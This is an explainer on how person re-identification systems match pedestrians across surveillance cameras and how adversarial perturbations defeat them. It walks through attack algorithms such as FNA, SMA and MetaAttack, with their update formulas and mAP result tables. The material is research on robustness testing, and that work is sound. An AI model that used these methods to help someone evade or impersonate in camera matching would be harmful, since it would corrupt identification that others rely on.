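# Adversarial robustness of person re-identification and defences based on feature invariance

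## What does a person re-identification system do, and what counts as an attack on it?

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the task of matching images of the same person taken by different cameras, or by one camera at different times. A user supplies a picture of a pedestrian, the query, and the system ranks a stored collection of pedestrian pictures, the gallery, by similarity to it. Most of the demand comes from video surveillance. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, describe tracing a suspect's movements from a single photo as a typical use. The task is hard because a person can look very different from one camera to the next. The survey *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) lists viewpoint, resolution, lighting, pose and occlusion among the causes. Neural networks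 now handle much of this variation, but an attacker can destroy their rankings with pixel changes too small to notice.

### From a video frame to a ranked list

A camera frame may show a dozen people. A pedestrian detector, usually a separate program, draws a box around each person, and the system cuts out the boxes. These crops are often poor. When Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) built the widely used benchmark Market-1501 in *Scalable Person Re-identification*, they found that misaligned boxes and missing body parts were common. They compared each detected box with one drawn by hand. They kept the crop as a good one if the overlap was more than 50% of the two boxes' combined area, counting the overlap once, and put it in the gallery as a distractor if the overlap was less than 20%.

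The next step turns each crop into a list of numbers, or vector. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2019) scales every crop to 256 by 128 pixels and passes it through ResNet-50, a standard image classification network. The part of the network that maps the crop to a vector is the feature encoder, and the vector is the image's feature. The system compares two images by the distance between their features, and no single entry in a feature has an assigned meaning. Features have 2,048 entries in the experiments in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020).

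Write $f(q)$ for the feature of the query and $f(g)$ for that of a gallery image. Most systems use either the Euclidean distance or the cosine distance:

$$d_{L2}(q,g)=\lVert f(q)-f(g)\rVert_2, \qquad d_{\cos}(q,g)=1-\frac{f(q)\cdot f(g)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert\,\lVert f(g)\rVert}.$$

The cosine distance compares only the directions of the vectors, not their lengths. The system computes this distance for every gallery image and sorts the gallery from nearest to furthest. Some systems then correct the order. The method in *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) moves a gallery image up if the query is also among that image's nearest neighbours, on the reasoning that true matches tend to be near neighbours of each other.

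This procedure does not establish who the person is, or even that they are in the gallery, because some image always ranks first. Ye and colleagues point out that most research assumes a correct match exists, whereas in practice the person may never have passed any of the cameras.

An operator who knows the camera and time of each gallery image can trace a person's route by confirming the correct images near the top of the ranking and putting them in time order. Software can do the same for everyone in view at once. The method in *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) detects pedestrians and extracts a re-ID feature from each bounding box. It then joins neighbouring boxes within one camera's video into short, reliable fragments, clusters the fragments into longer trajectories, and merges trajectories from different cameras. In *Features for Multi-Target Multi-Camera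 Tracking and Re-Identification*, Ristani and Tomasi (2018) trained one network whose features are used for both this kind of tracking and single-query search, so an attack on the features may also affect the tracker.

### How the encoder learns, and what remains of it at test time

Training needs many crops with identity labels, and usually combines two objectives. One treats re-ID as classification. On top of the encoder sits an identity classifier with one output for each person in the training set, and a softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities. For a batch of $n$ images $x_i$ with identities $y_i$, the cross-entropy loss is

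$$L_{id}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

An image adds about 0.11 to the sum if the classifier gives the right person a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. Training lowers the loss by making the features of different people easy to separate.

The triplet loss works on the distances themselves. It takes an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ that shows the same person, and a negative $n$ that shows somebody else:

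$$L_{tri}=\max\bigl(0,\; m+d(a,p)-d(a,n)\bigr).$$

The loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin $m$, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.3. A positive at distance 0.3 and a negative at 0.5 give a loss of 0.1, and so do distances of 1.3 and 1.5, because the loss depends only on the difference. The loss alone therefore does not force a person's images into a tight cluster.

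Most triplets contribute nothing to training. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, observe that a network soon learns to separate people in differently coloured clothes, and that further progress depends on hard cases, in which different people look alike or one person appears in very different poses. They therefore fill each batch with several images of each of several people and, for every anchor, pick the furthest positive and the nearest negative in the batch. Picking the hardest cases from the whole dataset would work less well because it would select too many outliers.

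The two losses can conflict. Luo and colleagues argue that cross-entropy mainly shapes the angles between features while the triplet loss shapes Euclidean distances, so one loss may fall while the other stalls or rises. They put a normalisation layer between the encoder and the classifier and applied one loss on each side of it. On Market-1501, this raised mean average precision, the main accuracy score in the field, from 81.7% to 85.7%.

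As Zhou and colleagues describe, the developer trains an encoder followed by a classifier, then discards the classifier and uses only the encoder for retrieval. The classifier's outputs stand for the people in the training set, so they are of no use for the people in the test set, who are all new. Bouniot and colleagues call this kind of task open-set, though Ye and colleagues use the term for searches in which the gallery may hold no image of the query person. Because there is no class label to change at test time, an attacker can only target the distance between features.

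Re-identification systems must handle new cameras as well as new people. In 2019, Luo and colleagues' best-scoring model ranked a correct image first for 86.4% of queries on the DukeMTMC-reID dataset when trained on that dataset, but for only 27.5% when trained on Market-1501. Leaving out the augmentation step that blanks out random rectangles in the training images raised the lower figure to 41.4%. Even without an attacker, features that separate strangers well in one camera network may separate them badly in another. The usual benchmarks do not measure this because they train and test on footage from the same cameras.

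### How researchers score a ranking

Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. It ignores the rest of the ranking, which is a weakness when a query has many correct matches; queries in Market-1501 have 14.8 on average. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed mean average precision (mAP), which scores the whole ranking for each query and averages these scores across queries.

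Take a gallery of five images, two of which show the query person. Suppose that the correct images land at ranks 1 and 3. Precision is the share of correct images down to a given rank, so it is 1/1 at the first correct image and 2/3 at the next. The average precision is the mean of these values, (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. If the correct images land at ranks 4 and 5 instead, the precisions are 1/4 and 2/5, and the average precision is about 0.33. Rank-1 counts the first ranking as a success and the other as a failure. It would also count ranks 1 and 5 as a full success, though the average precision there is only 0.70. (Zheng and colleagues define the score as the area under the precision-recall curve, and evaluation programs that interpolate this curve give slightly different values.)

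With five gallery images, the worst possible ordering still has an average precision of 0.33. Average precision can fall much lower in real galleries. With 19,732 gallery images, about 15 of them correct, the worst possible value is about 0.0004.

Without an attack, accuracy is high on the older benchmarks. Luo and colleagues reached 94.5% rank-1 and 85.9% mAP on Market-1501 in 2019, and Ye and colleagues reported 96.2% rank-1 for a method from the same period, above the 93.5% they cite for humans. Models in robustness experiments tend to be less accurate even before they are attacked. The undefended ResNet-50 that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 has 92.01% rank-1 and 78.49% mAP on Market-1501, and 83.80% rank-1 and 68.83% mAP on DukeMTMC-reID.

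### The four datasets

The images in Market-1501 come from six cameras in front of a campus supermarket. A detector cropped the gallery images, but people drew the query boxes by hand, since an operator could easily do so in practice. The scoring ignores gallery images from the query's own camera, so the system gets no credit for matching two nearly identical frames.

DukeMTMC-reID takes its name from DukeMTMC, a tracking dataset of 85 minutes of high-definition video from eight fixed outdoor cameras. MSMT17 is larger and harder. *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes 180 hours of video from twelve outdoor and three indoor cameras, recorded on four days with different weather. Only about a quarter of the people are in the training set, because labelling is expensive in practice. The best 2019 method in the survey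 by Ye and colleagues reached 60.8% mAP on MSMT17, against more than 91% on Market-1501. CUHK03 is the oldest of the four datasets. According to *Person Re-identification by Local Maximal Occurrence Representation and Metric Learning* (2014), six cameras recorded its footage over several months, but each person appears in only two views, which is why most tables list two cameras.

| Dataset | People | Images | Cameras | Training part | Test part | Counts from |
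|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 1,501 | 32,668 | 6 | 750 people, 12,936 images | 751 people, 3,368 queries, 19,732 gallery images | Bouniot and colleagues |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 1,404 | 36,411 | 8 | 702 people, 16,522 images | 702 people, 2,228 queries, 17,661 gallery images | Bouniot and colleagues |
| MSMT17 | 4,101 | 126,441 | 15 | 1,041 people, 32,621 images | 3,060 people, 11,659 queries, 82,161 gallery images | Wei and colleagues |
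| CUHK03 | 1,467 | 14,096 | 2 per person | 767 people | 700 people | Zhong and colleagues |

Published dataset counts do not always agree. Wei and colleagues list 1,812 people for the Duke set. For CUHK03 they list 28,192 images, exactly twice the 14,096 listed by Zhong and colleagues, probably because the dataset exists in two versions, one with hand-drawn boxes and one with detector boxes. Ye and colleagues list 13,164 images. A CUHK03 score therefore means little without knowing which version of the dataset and which split of the people were used.

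### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that an attacker computes for an image $x$ in order to make the model fail. The attacked image is $\hat{x}=x+\delta$, under the condition

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $j$ runs over all the colour values in the image, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that any one value may change. Researchers usually state it on the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit image. With $\varepsilon=8$, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Each change is slight, but the attacker may adjust all 98,304 values in a colour crop of 256 by 128 pixels. The attack program clips the image back into the permitted range after every step of the computation.

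Bouniot and colleagues report most of their results at a budget of 5, and Zhou and colleagues at 8 and 10. The budget is only a rough guide to whether people can see the perturbation. Bouniot and colleagues note that people begin to notice perturbations at larger values, but the point at which this happens depends on the picture, since noise that is invisible on a patterned shirt may show on a plain wall.

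All of this happens at test time, on a trained model. In a backdoor attack, such as the one in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022), the attacker instead interferes with training so that the model later reacts to a hidden trigger.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the feature. In a black-box attack, the attacker must find a perturbation without this access. White-box results show how fragile a model is in the worst case, but not how likely it is that someone could carry out the attack on a system whose model is private.

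An attacker may want to avoid being matched (evasion) or to be matched to someone else (impersonation). For evasion, the perturbation moves the image's feature away from those of the person's other images, so those images fall in the ranking. For impersonation, it moves the feature towards those of the chosen person's images. A fall in mAP is a good measure of evasion, but it doesn't show who ranked first instead. To show that an impersonation worked, an experimenter has to check whether the chosen person reached the top.

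An attack's effect also depends on which image the attacker can alter. Bouniot and colleagues perturb the query and leave the gallery clean. But when someone wants to escape surveillance, the operator normally chooses the query, and the person's own pictures are in the gallery. The distance between two images is the same whichever one carries a given perturbation, but the choice matters a great deal in a full search. One perturbed query disrupts the entire ranking, while one perturbed gallery image changes little besides its own position, so the person would have to perturb every picture the cameras took of them.

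## How can a change too small to see make the system return the wrong person?

An encoder computes each entry of a feature from all the colour values in the crop, so a small change to every value can add up to a large change in the entry. Suppose, for simplicity, that entry $k$ of the feature were a plain weighted sum of the colour values $x_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ would then shift it by

$$f_k(x+\delta)-f_k(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j .$$

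Zhou and colleagues scale their crops to 384 by 128 pixels. With three colours per pixel, that makes 147,456 values. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative, which gives all the terms in the sum the same sign. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, the total shift is

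$$147{,}456\times 0.001\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 4.6 .$$

Each value contributes only about 0.00003 to the shift of 4.6. Random noise of the same strength causes a much smaller shift because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.001 and a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the typical shift is about 0.012, 384 times smaller. A system can therefore cope with a grainy camera and still fail on an adversarial perturbation that looks no worse. Whether a shift of 4.6 is enough to change a ranking depends on how much that entry of the feature vector normally differs between people.

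Real encoders are more complicated than weighted sums. ResNet-50 sets negative intermediate values to zero in layer after layer, so a pixel's influence depends on the rest of the image and changes as the attack proceeds. Attackers replace the weights with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each colour value but is accurate only close to the current image. A perturbation also affects all 2,048 entries at once, and a pixel change that raises one entry may lower another. Some changes are impossible, such as darkening a black pixel. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and try to change a distance between features instead of a single entry.

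### Why attacks on a class carry over badly

An attack on an image classifier typically lowers the probability of the right class. In re-ID there is no right class, because the people in the test set are new, but an attacker who has the classifier discarded after training can still use it. *Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) took the training identity that the classifier rated most probable, treated it as the query's class, and lowered its probability. This changes the feature, because the classifier computes its scores from the feature as $Wf+b$, with $W$ and $b$ fixed. But it pushes the feature away from the weights of one training identity, who is a different person from the one in the query, so it may not push the feature away from the query person's other images.

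Suppose features have only two entries, and a classifier chooses training person A when the first entry is larger and B when the second is. A query image of somebody new has the feature (0.52, 0.48), so the classifier chooses A. An attack moves the feature to (0.48, 0.52), and the classifier chooses B. Another image of the same person, at (0.51, 0.51), is about 0.03 away from the query both before and after the attack. An image of a different person, at (0.90, 0.10), is 0.54 away before the attack and 0.59 away after it. The attack has changed the class, but the correct image still ranks first.

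A real attack would continue past the boundary between the classes, so it would do more harm than this. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) measured the harm by applying the same iterative method to a ResNet-50 in two ways, on Market-1501 with a budget of 5. The attack lowered mAP from 77.52% to 52.93% when it targeted the class, and to 0.37% when it targeted the distance between features.

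### Turning a feature away from itself

The opposite-direction feature attack, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in the same 2018 paper, ignores the classifier and works on the feature of the query. It tries to turn the feature until it points the opposite way. With $\hat{x}$ for the attacked image, the attacker minimises

$$J(\hat{x})=\left\lVert \frac{f(\hat{x})}{\lVert f(\hat{x})\rVert}+\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\right\rVert^2 .$$

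The reasoning is that the query's true matches have features close to $f(x)$, so a feature that points away from $f(x)$ also points away from them. The attack needs no other image. It starts from the original image and repeats the update

$$\hat{x}_{n+1}=\Pi\bigl(\hat{x}_n-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(\hat{x}_n))\bigr).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each colour value should change, so almost every value moves by the full step size $\alpha$. The operation $\Pi$ is the clipping that follows every step. Zheng and colleagues used steps of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps by the budget, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. (The update printed in the paper steps from the original image each time, evidently a slip, since the method is iterative.)

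They compared it with three attacks on the class, using a ResNet-50 that had 70.28% mAP on Market-1501 without an attack. The first takes a single gradient step to lower the probability of the most probable identity, and the second takes several steps with the same aim. The third, the least-likely-class attack, raises the probability of the training identity that the classifier rates lowest. The table gives the mAP after each attack, in per cent.

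| Attack on the query | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, one step | 62.33 | 47.26 | 25.16 | 5.74 |
| Class, several steps | 61.76 | 43.02 | 18.60 | 7.77 |
| Least likely class | 63.93 | 49.17 | 17.93 | 3.09 |
| Opposite direction | 63.93 | 38.24 | 7.84 | 0.72 |

Attacking the feature works better than attacking the class only at budgets of 4 or more. With a large budget, attacks on the class ruin the ranking too. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) describes attacks on the class as inapplicable to open-set models, which is too strong. The abstract of *U-Turn* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the opposite-direction paper, makes the more defensible claim that these attacks affect features only indirectly and therefore work less well.

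A test on ordinary classification supports this explanation. It used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with the same ten classes in training and testing. With a budget of 4, the attack that takes several steps against the class cut accuracy from 93.14% to 4.98%, while the opposite-direction attack cut it to 27.58%. Each attack was more effective than the other on the task whose test procedure it targets, at least at this budget.

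The exact gradient of the opposite-direction objective is zero at the start of the attack, so it gives no direction for the first step. Expanding the square shows that $J$ equals 2 plus twice the cosine similarity between the attacked feature and the original one. The two features are identical at the start, so the similarity is 1 and $J$ is at its maximum, 4, where the gradient is zero. The gradient printed in the paper is nonzero there only because it leaves out the effect of dividing the feature by its length. The attack also cannot reverse the direction of the feature that Zheng and colleagues used. A standard ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero just before the final averaging, so no entry of the feature can be negative, and the angle between two such features is at most 90 degrees.

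### Gradient attacks on a distance

Bai and colleagues adapted three known attacks on classifiers by replacing the classification loss with a distance between features. The attacker picks a reference image $r$, and the program changes the attacked image $x$ to increase or decrease the distance between their features. Bouniot and colleagues call such a reference a guide. The attack increases the distance to a pushing guide, which shows the same person as $x$, and decreases the distance to a pulling guide, which shows someone else.

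The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, spends the whole budget in one step:

$$\hat{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, d(x,r)\bigr).$$

This is the linear calculation from the start of the section, with the gradient in place of the weights. The iterative version takes steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$\hat{x}_{n+1}=\Pi\bigl(\hat{x}_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla d(\hat{x}_n,r))\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}_0=x .$$

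The momentum version keeps a running sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction from step to step:

$$m_{n+1}=\mu\, m_n+\frac{\nabla d(\hat{x}_n,r)}{\lVert\nabla d(\hat{x}_n,r)\rVert_1},\qquad \hat{x}_{n+1}=\Pi\bigl(\hat{x}_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{n+1})\bigr).$$

These formulas push the image away from the guide. For a pull, the attacker turns the plus sign before the step into a minus.

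Bai and colleagues ran all three attacks on four models, three trained with cross-entropy and one with the triplet loss. They perturbed gallery images and used the query as the guide. On Market-1501, the models' mAP on clean images was between 67.86% and 79.08%. With a perturbation budget of 5, the single-step attack reduced it to between 4.3% and 10.5%, the iterative version to between 0.2% and 0.5%, and the momentum version to between 0.4% and 1.0%. One linear step therefore removes most of the mAP, and recomputing the gradient removes nearly all the rest. The momentum version is slightly weaker here, but its perturbations work better on models that the attacker has not seen.

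In one example from Bai and colleagues, a query had a similarity of 0.829 to a correct gallery image and 0.120 to an image of someone else before the attack. After the attack on the two gallery images, the similarities were 0.105 and 0.803. In another example, a pulling attack filled many of the top places for a female query with pictures of men. These examples show that impersonation is possible, but not how often it works, because Bai and colleagues give no success rate for it.

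The method works with any distance that has a gradient. Bai and colleagues also tried a learned distance, which accounts for correlations between feature entries. The attack was weaker when the attacker used one distance and the system ranked by the other, so an attacker who knows the encoder but not the distance loses some of the white-box advantage.

A guide can be hard to get. Someone who wants to hide in a gallery does not know which picture an operator will search with. Pictures of strangers are easy to find, but a second picture of the right person may not be available.

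### SMA, an attack with no guide but the image itself

Bouniot and colleagues designed the Self Metric Attack (SMA) for an attacker who has only the image to be attacked. SMA uses the original image as the pushing guide for its own altered copy. It maximises $d(\hat{x},x)$ under the usual budget:

$$\hat{x}_0=x+\eta,\qquad \hat{x}_{n+1}=\Pi\bigl(\hat{x}_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla d(\hat{x}_n,x))\bigr).$$

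The term $\eta$ is random noise no larger than the budget. Bouniot and colleagues say only that it makes the computation possible, but the reason follows from the distance. An image is at distance zero from itself, and no distance can be lower, so the original image lies at the bottom of a valley. For the squared Euclidean distance the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\hat{x}}\lVert f(\hat{x})-f(x)\rVert_2^2=2A^{\top}\bigl(f(\hat{x})-f(x)\bigr),$$

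where the matrix $A$ holds the rates at which each feature entry changes with each colour value. At $\hat{x}=x$ the bracket is zero, and so is the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so the program would return the original image however many steps it took. The cosine distance has the same flat bottom. The ordinary Euclidean distance, without the square, comes to a sharp point there and has no gradient.

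The gradient is zero at the original image, so the attack starts by adding a little noise $\eta$. Close to the original, the features change by roughly $A\eta$, where $A$ is the encoder's Jacobian, and the gradient of the squared feature distance is about $2A^{\top}A\eta$. Multiplying by $A^{\top}A$ amplifies the parts of the noise to which the encoder reacts most strongly and suppresses the rest. The initial noise can therefore be random, since following the gradient soon turns it into a change that strongly affects the features.

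Moving a feature away from where it started also moves it away from the person's other images, provided that these lie close to the original. Bouniot and colleagues derive this from the triangle inequality, by which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through another. If $y$ is another image of the same person, then

$$d(\hat{x},y)\;\ge\; d(\hat{x},x)-d(x,y).$$

If the attack moves an image's feature 1.2 away from its original position, and another image's feature was 0.4 from that position, the two features are now at least 0.8 apart. This minimum follows from the triangle inequality, which Euclidean distance always obeys. Cosine distance does not always obey it, but the attack works on that distance as well.

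### FNA, and when to push or pull

The system ranks images by their distance from the query, so an attack that pushes the query away from its correct matches changes the top result only if someone else's image ends up closer. If the attack moves the query to a distance of 1.5 from all its matches, but every other person is at least 1.6 away, the matches still fill the top of the list. Bouniot and colleagues give this as the drawback of pushing, because the query's feature may move towards a region with no other people's features and then have to travel further before the order changes.

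Pulling, in contrast, brings the feature close to another person's, but the query's own matches may not be far behind. Suppose the other person's 15 images take the first 15 places and the 15 correct ones take the next 15. The impersonation has succeeded completely and the query fails on rank-1, yet its average precision is still about 32%. Bouniot and colleagues point to an earlier attack on general image retrieval that pulled queries towards a chosen target and had little effect on mAP.

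The Furthest-Negative Attack (FNA) pushes and pulls at once. It needs a set of labelled images with several pictures of the attacked person and several of other people. For each other identity in the set, the program averages the features and measures the distance from the attacked image to this average. The identity with the largest distance supplies the pulling guides $N$, and the other images of the attacked person supply the pushing guides $P$. The attack then maximises

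$$F(\hat{x})=\sum_{r\in P} d(\hat{x},r)-\sum_{r\in N} d(\hat{x},r)$$

with the update

$$\hat{x}_{n+1}=\Pi\bigl(\hat{x}_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla F(\hat{x}_n))\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}_0=x .$$

FNA can start from the original image because that image is already some distance from its guides, so the gradient is not zero. Using several guides makes the direction depend less on the peculiarities of any one picture. The furthest identity is a good target because a feature that moves towards it also tends to move away from the person's other images. The nearest other identity would be easier to reach, but the true matches would be close to it too.

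Bouniot and colleagues tested these ideas by switching off parts of FNA and varying the budget. They used a ResNet-50 classification model on Market-1501 with the Euclidean distance, and about four guides of each kind. Pushing alone did more damage than pulling alone at budgets below 5. From 5 upwards, pulling towards the furthest identity did more damage, presumably because the feature could move far enough to get near it. Pulling towards a randomly chosen identity was weaker than pushing at every budget they tried. Using both kinds of guide always did the most damage.

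Later attacks still combine pushes and pulls. *Image-Level Adaptive Adversarial Ranking for Person Re-Identification* (2024) calculates separate weights for the two, whereas FNA weights every guide equally. It also uses a generative network to produce the attacked images.

### How far the rankings fall

Bouniot and colleagues compared the attacks on perturbed queries. Each attack ran for 15 steps, changing colour values by 1 at a time and keeping them within 5 of the original. A value can reach that limit in five steps, which leaves ten for corrections. The table gives mAP on Market-1501, in per cent, for two ResNet-50 models. "Single guide" refers to the iterative attack of Bai and colleagues. The guides came from the query set.

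| Model and distance | No attack | Opposite direction | Single guide | SMA | FNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, Euclidean | 76.02 | 43.73 | 3.20 | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| Classification, cosine | 77.53 | 75.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Triplet, Euclidean | 67.72 | 25.65 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Triplet, cosine | 67.22 | 63.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SMA does about as well as the single-guide attack without any extra picture, so a lack of guides is little protection. The opposite-direction attack also uses only the image itself, and with the cosine distance it has the same objective as SMA, since minimising $J$ maximises the cosine distance from the original feature. Yet it leaves the classification model with 75.65% mAP, while SMA leaves it with 0.26%. Bouniot and colleagues do not explain this gap. The likely reason is the starting point rather than the idea of reversing features,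 because SMA adds noise and the opposite-direction attack begins where the gradient is zero. The Euclidean results fit this explanation. If the attacker measures the plain Euclidean distance to the opposite feature, the gradient at the start is not zero, and the attack does real damage.

For a typical Market-1501 query, a random ranking of the gallery has an average precision of about 0.12%, and the worst possible ranking has about 0.04%. FNA's 0.53% on the classification model with the Euclidean distance is still a little better than chance. The scores of 0.05% to 0.07% elsewhere in the table are worse than chance, so in those cases the attack pushes the right person's images towards the bottom of the ranking.

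Performance falls further for the triplet model than for the classification model, as it did in the experiments of Bai and colleagues. Results are similar on DukeMTMC-reID, where FNA lowers mAP from 64.85% to 0.29% for the classification model with the Euclidean distance, and from 60.83% to 0.06% for the triplet model.

The attacks also take little computing time. On one Titan X graphics card, Bouniot and colleagues needed 250 seconds to attack all 3,368 queries with SMA and 310 seconds with FNA, less than a tenth of a second per image. The harder requirement to meet is access to the model's weights.

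Newer and more accurate models have not removed the weakness. Zhou and colleagues report that an undefended ResNet-50 falls from 78.49% to 0.20% mAP on Market-1501 under FNA, with a budget of 8, 16 steps and the Euclidean distance. Its rank-1 drops from 92.01% to 0.17%, so a correct match ranks first in about six of 3,368 queries. They appear to have taken this baseline from a slightly earlier paper, published in 2024, on another defence. The budget is also larger than the one Bouniot and colleagues used, so the 0.20% is not evidence that models became more fragile after 2020.

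Their supplement adds a deeper network, ResNet-101, with a clean mAP of 86.06%. FNA reduces this to 0.23%, so nearly eight points of extra accuracy gave it no useful protection. The undefended ResNet-50 falls to 0.13% mAP on MSMT17 and 0.10% on CUHK03. APNet, which adds an attention mechanism to focus on informative parts of the image, falls to 0.72% on Market-1501. These are all convolutional networks. Zhou and colleagues also used a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but only to make perturbations for attacks on other models, so their results do not show how well an undefended transformer would withstand FNA.

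## Can an attacker succeed without access to the model?

The attacks described so far need the target model's weights, which a surveillance operator has no reason to publish. An attacker can instead compute a perturbation on another re-ID model, the surrogate, and use it against the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, states the usual conditions for testing such an attack. The attacker knows everything about the surrogate but not the target's weights or gradients, and sends the target no images while preparing the attack.

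The difficulty of the attack depends on how much the target model differs from the surrogate. The target may have a different architecture, different training data, or both, and an attacker who knows nothing about the camera network has to expect both.

### Why a perturbation for one model can fool another

Take again the simplified encoder in which a feature entry is a weighted sum of colour values, with weights of equal size, and a white-box attack shifts the sum by 4.6. Now suppose the attacker knows only the surrogate's weights and copies their signs. Where the target's weight has the same sign, the change helps the attack, and where the sign differs, it works against it. If a share $p$ of the signs agree, the shift in the target is

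$$(2p-1)\times 4.6 .$$

If 55% of the signs agree, the shift is 0.46, which is a tenth of the white-box shift but 38 times the 0.012 that random noise typically causes. So even a slight resemblance between two models gives the attacker a large advantage over noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which is also about general image models, similarly attributes transfer to pixels that related models are all sensitive to.

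*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* shows how much a re-ID attack's success can depend on whether the target resembles the model used to make the attack. One additive perturbation, made on a ResNet-50 model, lowered mAP on Market-1501 from 85.4% to 26.3% for BOT, which also uses a ResNet. mAP fell only from 77.2% to 68.6% for LSRO, which uses a different convolutional network called DenseNet, and from 86.6% to 80.0% for TransReID, a vision transformer.

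### From a perturbation generator to a single perturbation

SMA and FNA solve a new optimisation problem for every image. MisRank, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead trains a network, the generator, to output a perturbation for each image it receives. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, and the generator learns to keep its changes inconspicuous by producing images that the discriminator misclassifies as clean. After training, the attacker needs only one pass through the generator per image.

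*Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2022) compared MisRank with other attacks at a budget of 8 on two kinds of re-ID model, both built on ResNet-50. IDE describes the image as a whole, while PCB divides it into horizontal stripes and describes each one. On Market-1501, MisRank lowered the mAP of the IDE model they trained it on from 78.2% to 19.2%. When they used it on a PCB model trained on DukeMTMC-reID, mAP fell only from 68.0% to 57.6%.

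A universal perturbation is simpler still, because the attacker computes one pattern and adds it to every image. In the weighted sum, the shift $\sum_j w_j\delta_j$ does not depend on the image, so a pattern that moves one person's feature moves everyone's by the same amount. The shifts would cancel in this simplified encoder if the attacker added the pattern to both the query and the gallery, but the experiments perturb only the query. Real encoders are not linear, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works on many training images at once.

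UAP-Retrieval, an earlier universal attack on image retrieval, reduced the same IDE model to 3.6% mAP. A universal version of SMA, which Yang and colleagues made for the comparison, reduced it to 1.5%. Both did far more damage here than MisRank, although MisRank can adapt its perturbation to each image. In all these tests, Yang and colleagues kept the query and gallery images out of the training, so the attacker does not need to see an image before attacking it.

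### MetaAttack

The universal attack that Yang and colleagues developed themselves, MetaAttack, has two parts:

$$\hat{x}=h(x)+\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is a universal perturbation and $h$ is a learned colour shift that replaces each colour with a slightly different one. With a budget of 8, a navy blue of (30, 40, 90) might become (38, 32, 98), and every pixel of that colour changes in the same way. The attack learns the shift at 15,625 points spread evenly through the colour space and interpolates between them. The perturbation and the colour shift share one budget, so their combined change to a colour value may not exceed 8.

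As in FNA, training adjusts $h$ and $\delta$ with a push and a pull, but it takes both guide pictures from the training batch. One is a hard picture of the same person, and the other is the furthest picture of someone else.

The "Meta" in the name stands for meta-learning. The program makes a trial update to the attack using a batch of real images, then tests the updated attack on PersonX, a set of 39,852 computer-generated pictures of 410 people. It then undoes the trial update and updates the original attack with the gradients from both steps. An update that exploits a peculiarity of the real dataset works poorly on PersonX, so the procedure favours changes that work on both.

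The table gives mAP in per cent after attacks that Yang and colleagues trained on an IDE model and Market-1501, with meta-learning and a budget of 8.

| Target | No attack | Colour shift only | Additive only | MetaAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE, Market-1501 (the surrogate itself) | 78.2 | 18.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| IDE, Duke | 66.7 | 15.4 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| PCB, Market-1501 | 76.7 | 22.4 | 60.4 | 26.6 |
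| PCB, Duke | 68.0 | 13.6 | 51.7 | 17.0 |

Changing only the dataset barely protects the target. Changing the architecture protects it more, even though both architectures use the same underlying network. When the dataset and architecture both change, MetaAttack still cuts rank-1 accuracy from 84.1% to 27.3%, so about a quarter of the queries return the right person first.

Meta-learning strengthened the attack on the IDE model on Duke more than the extra images did. With neither, the attack reduced mAP to 11.4%. Adding PersonX to the ordinary training data lowered this to 10.7%, while using PersonX for meta-learning lowered it to 2.4%. On the PCB model trained on Market-1501, however, meta-learning weakened the attack, leaving mAP at 26.6% compared with 22.9% without it.

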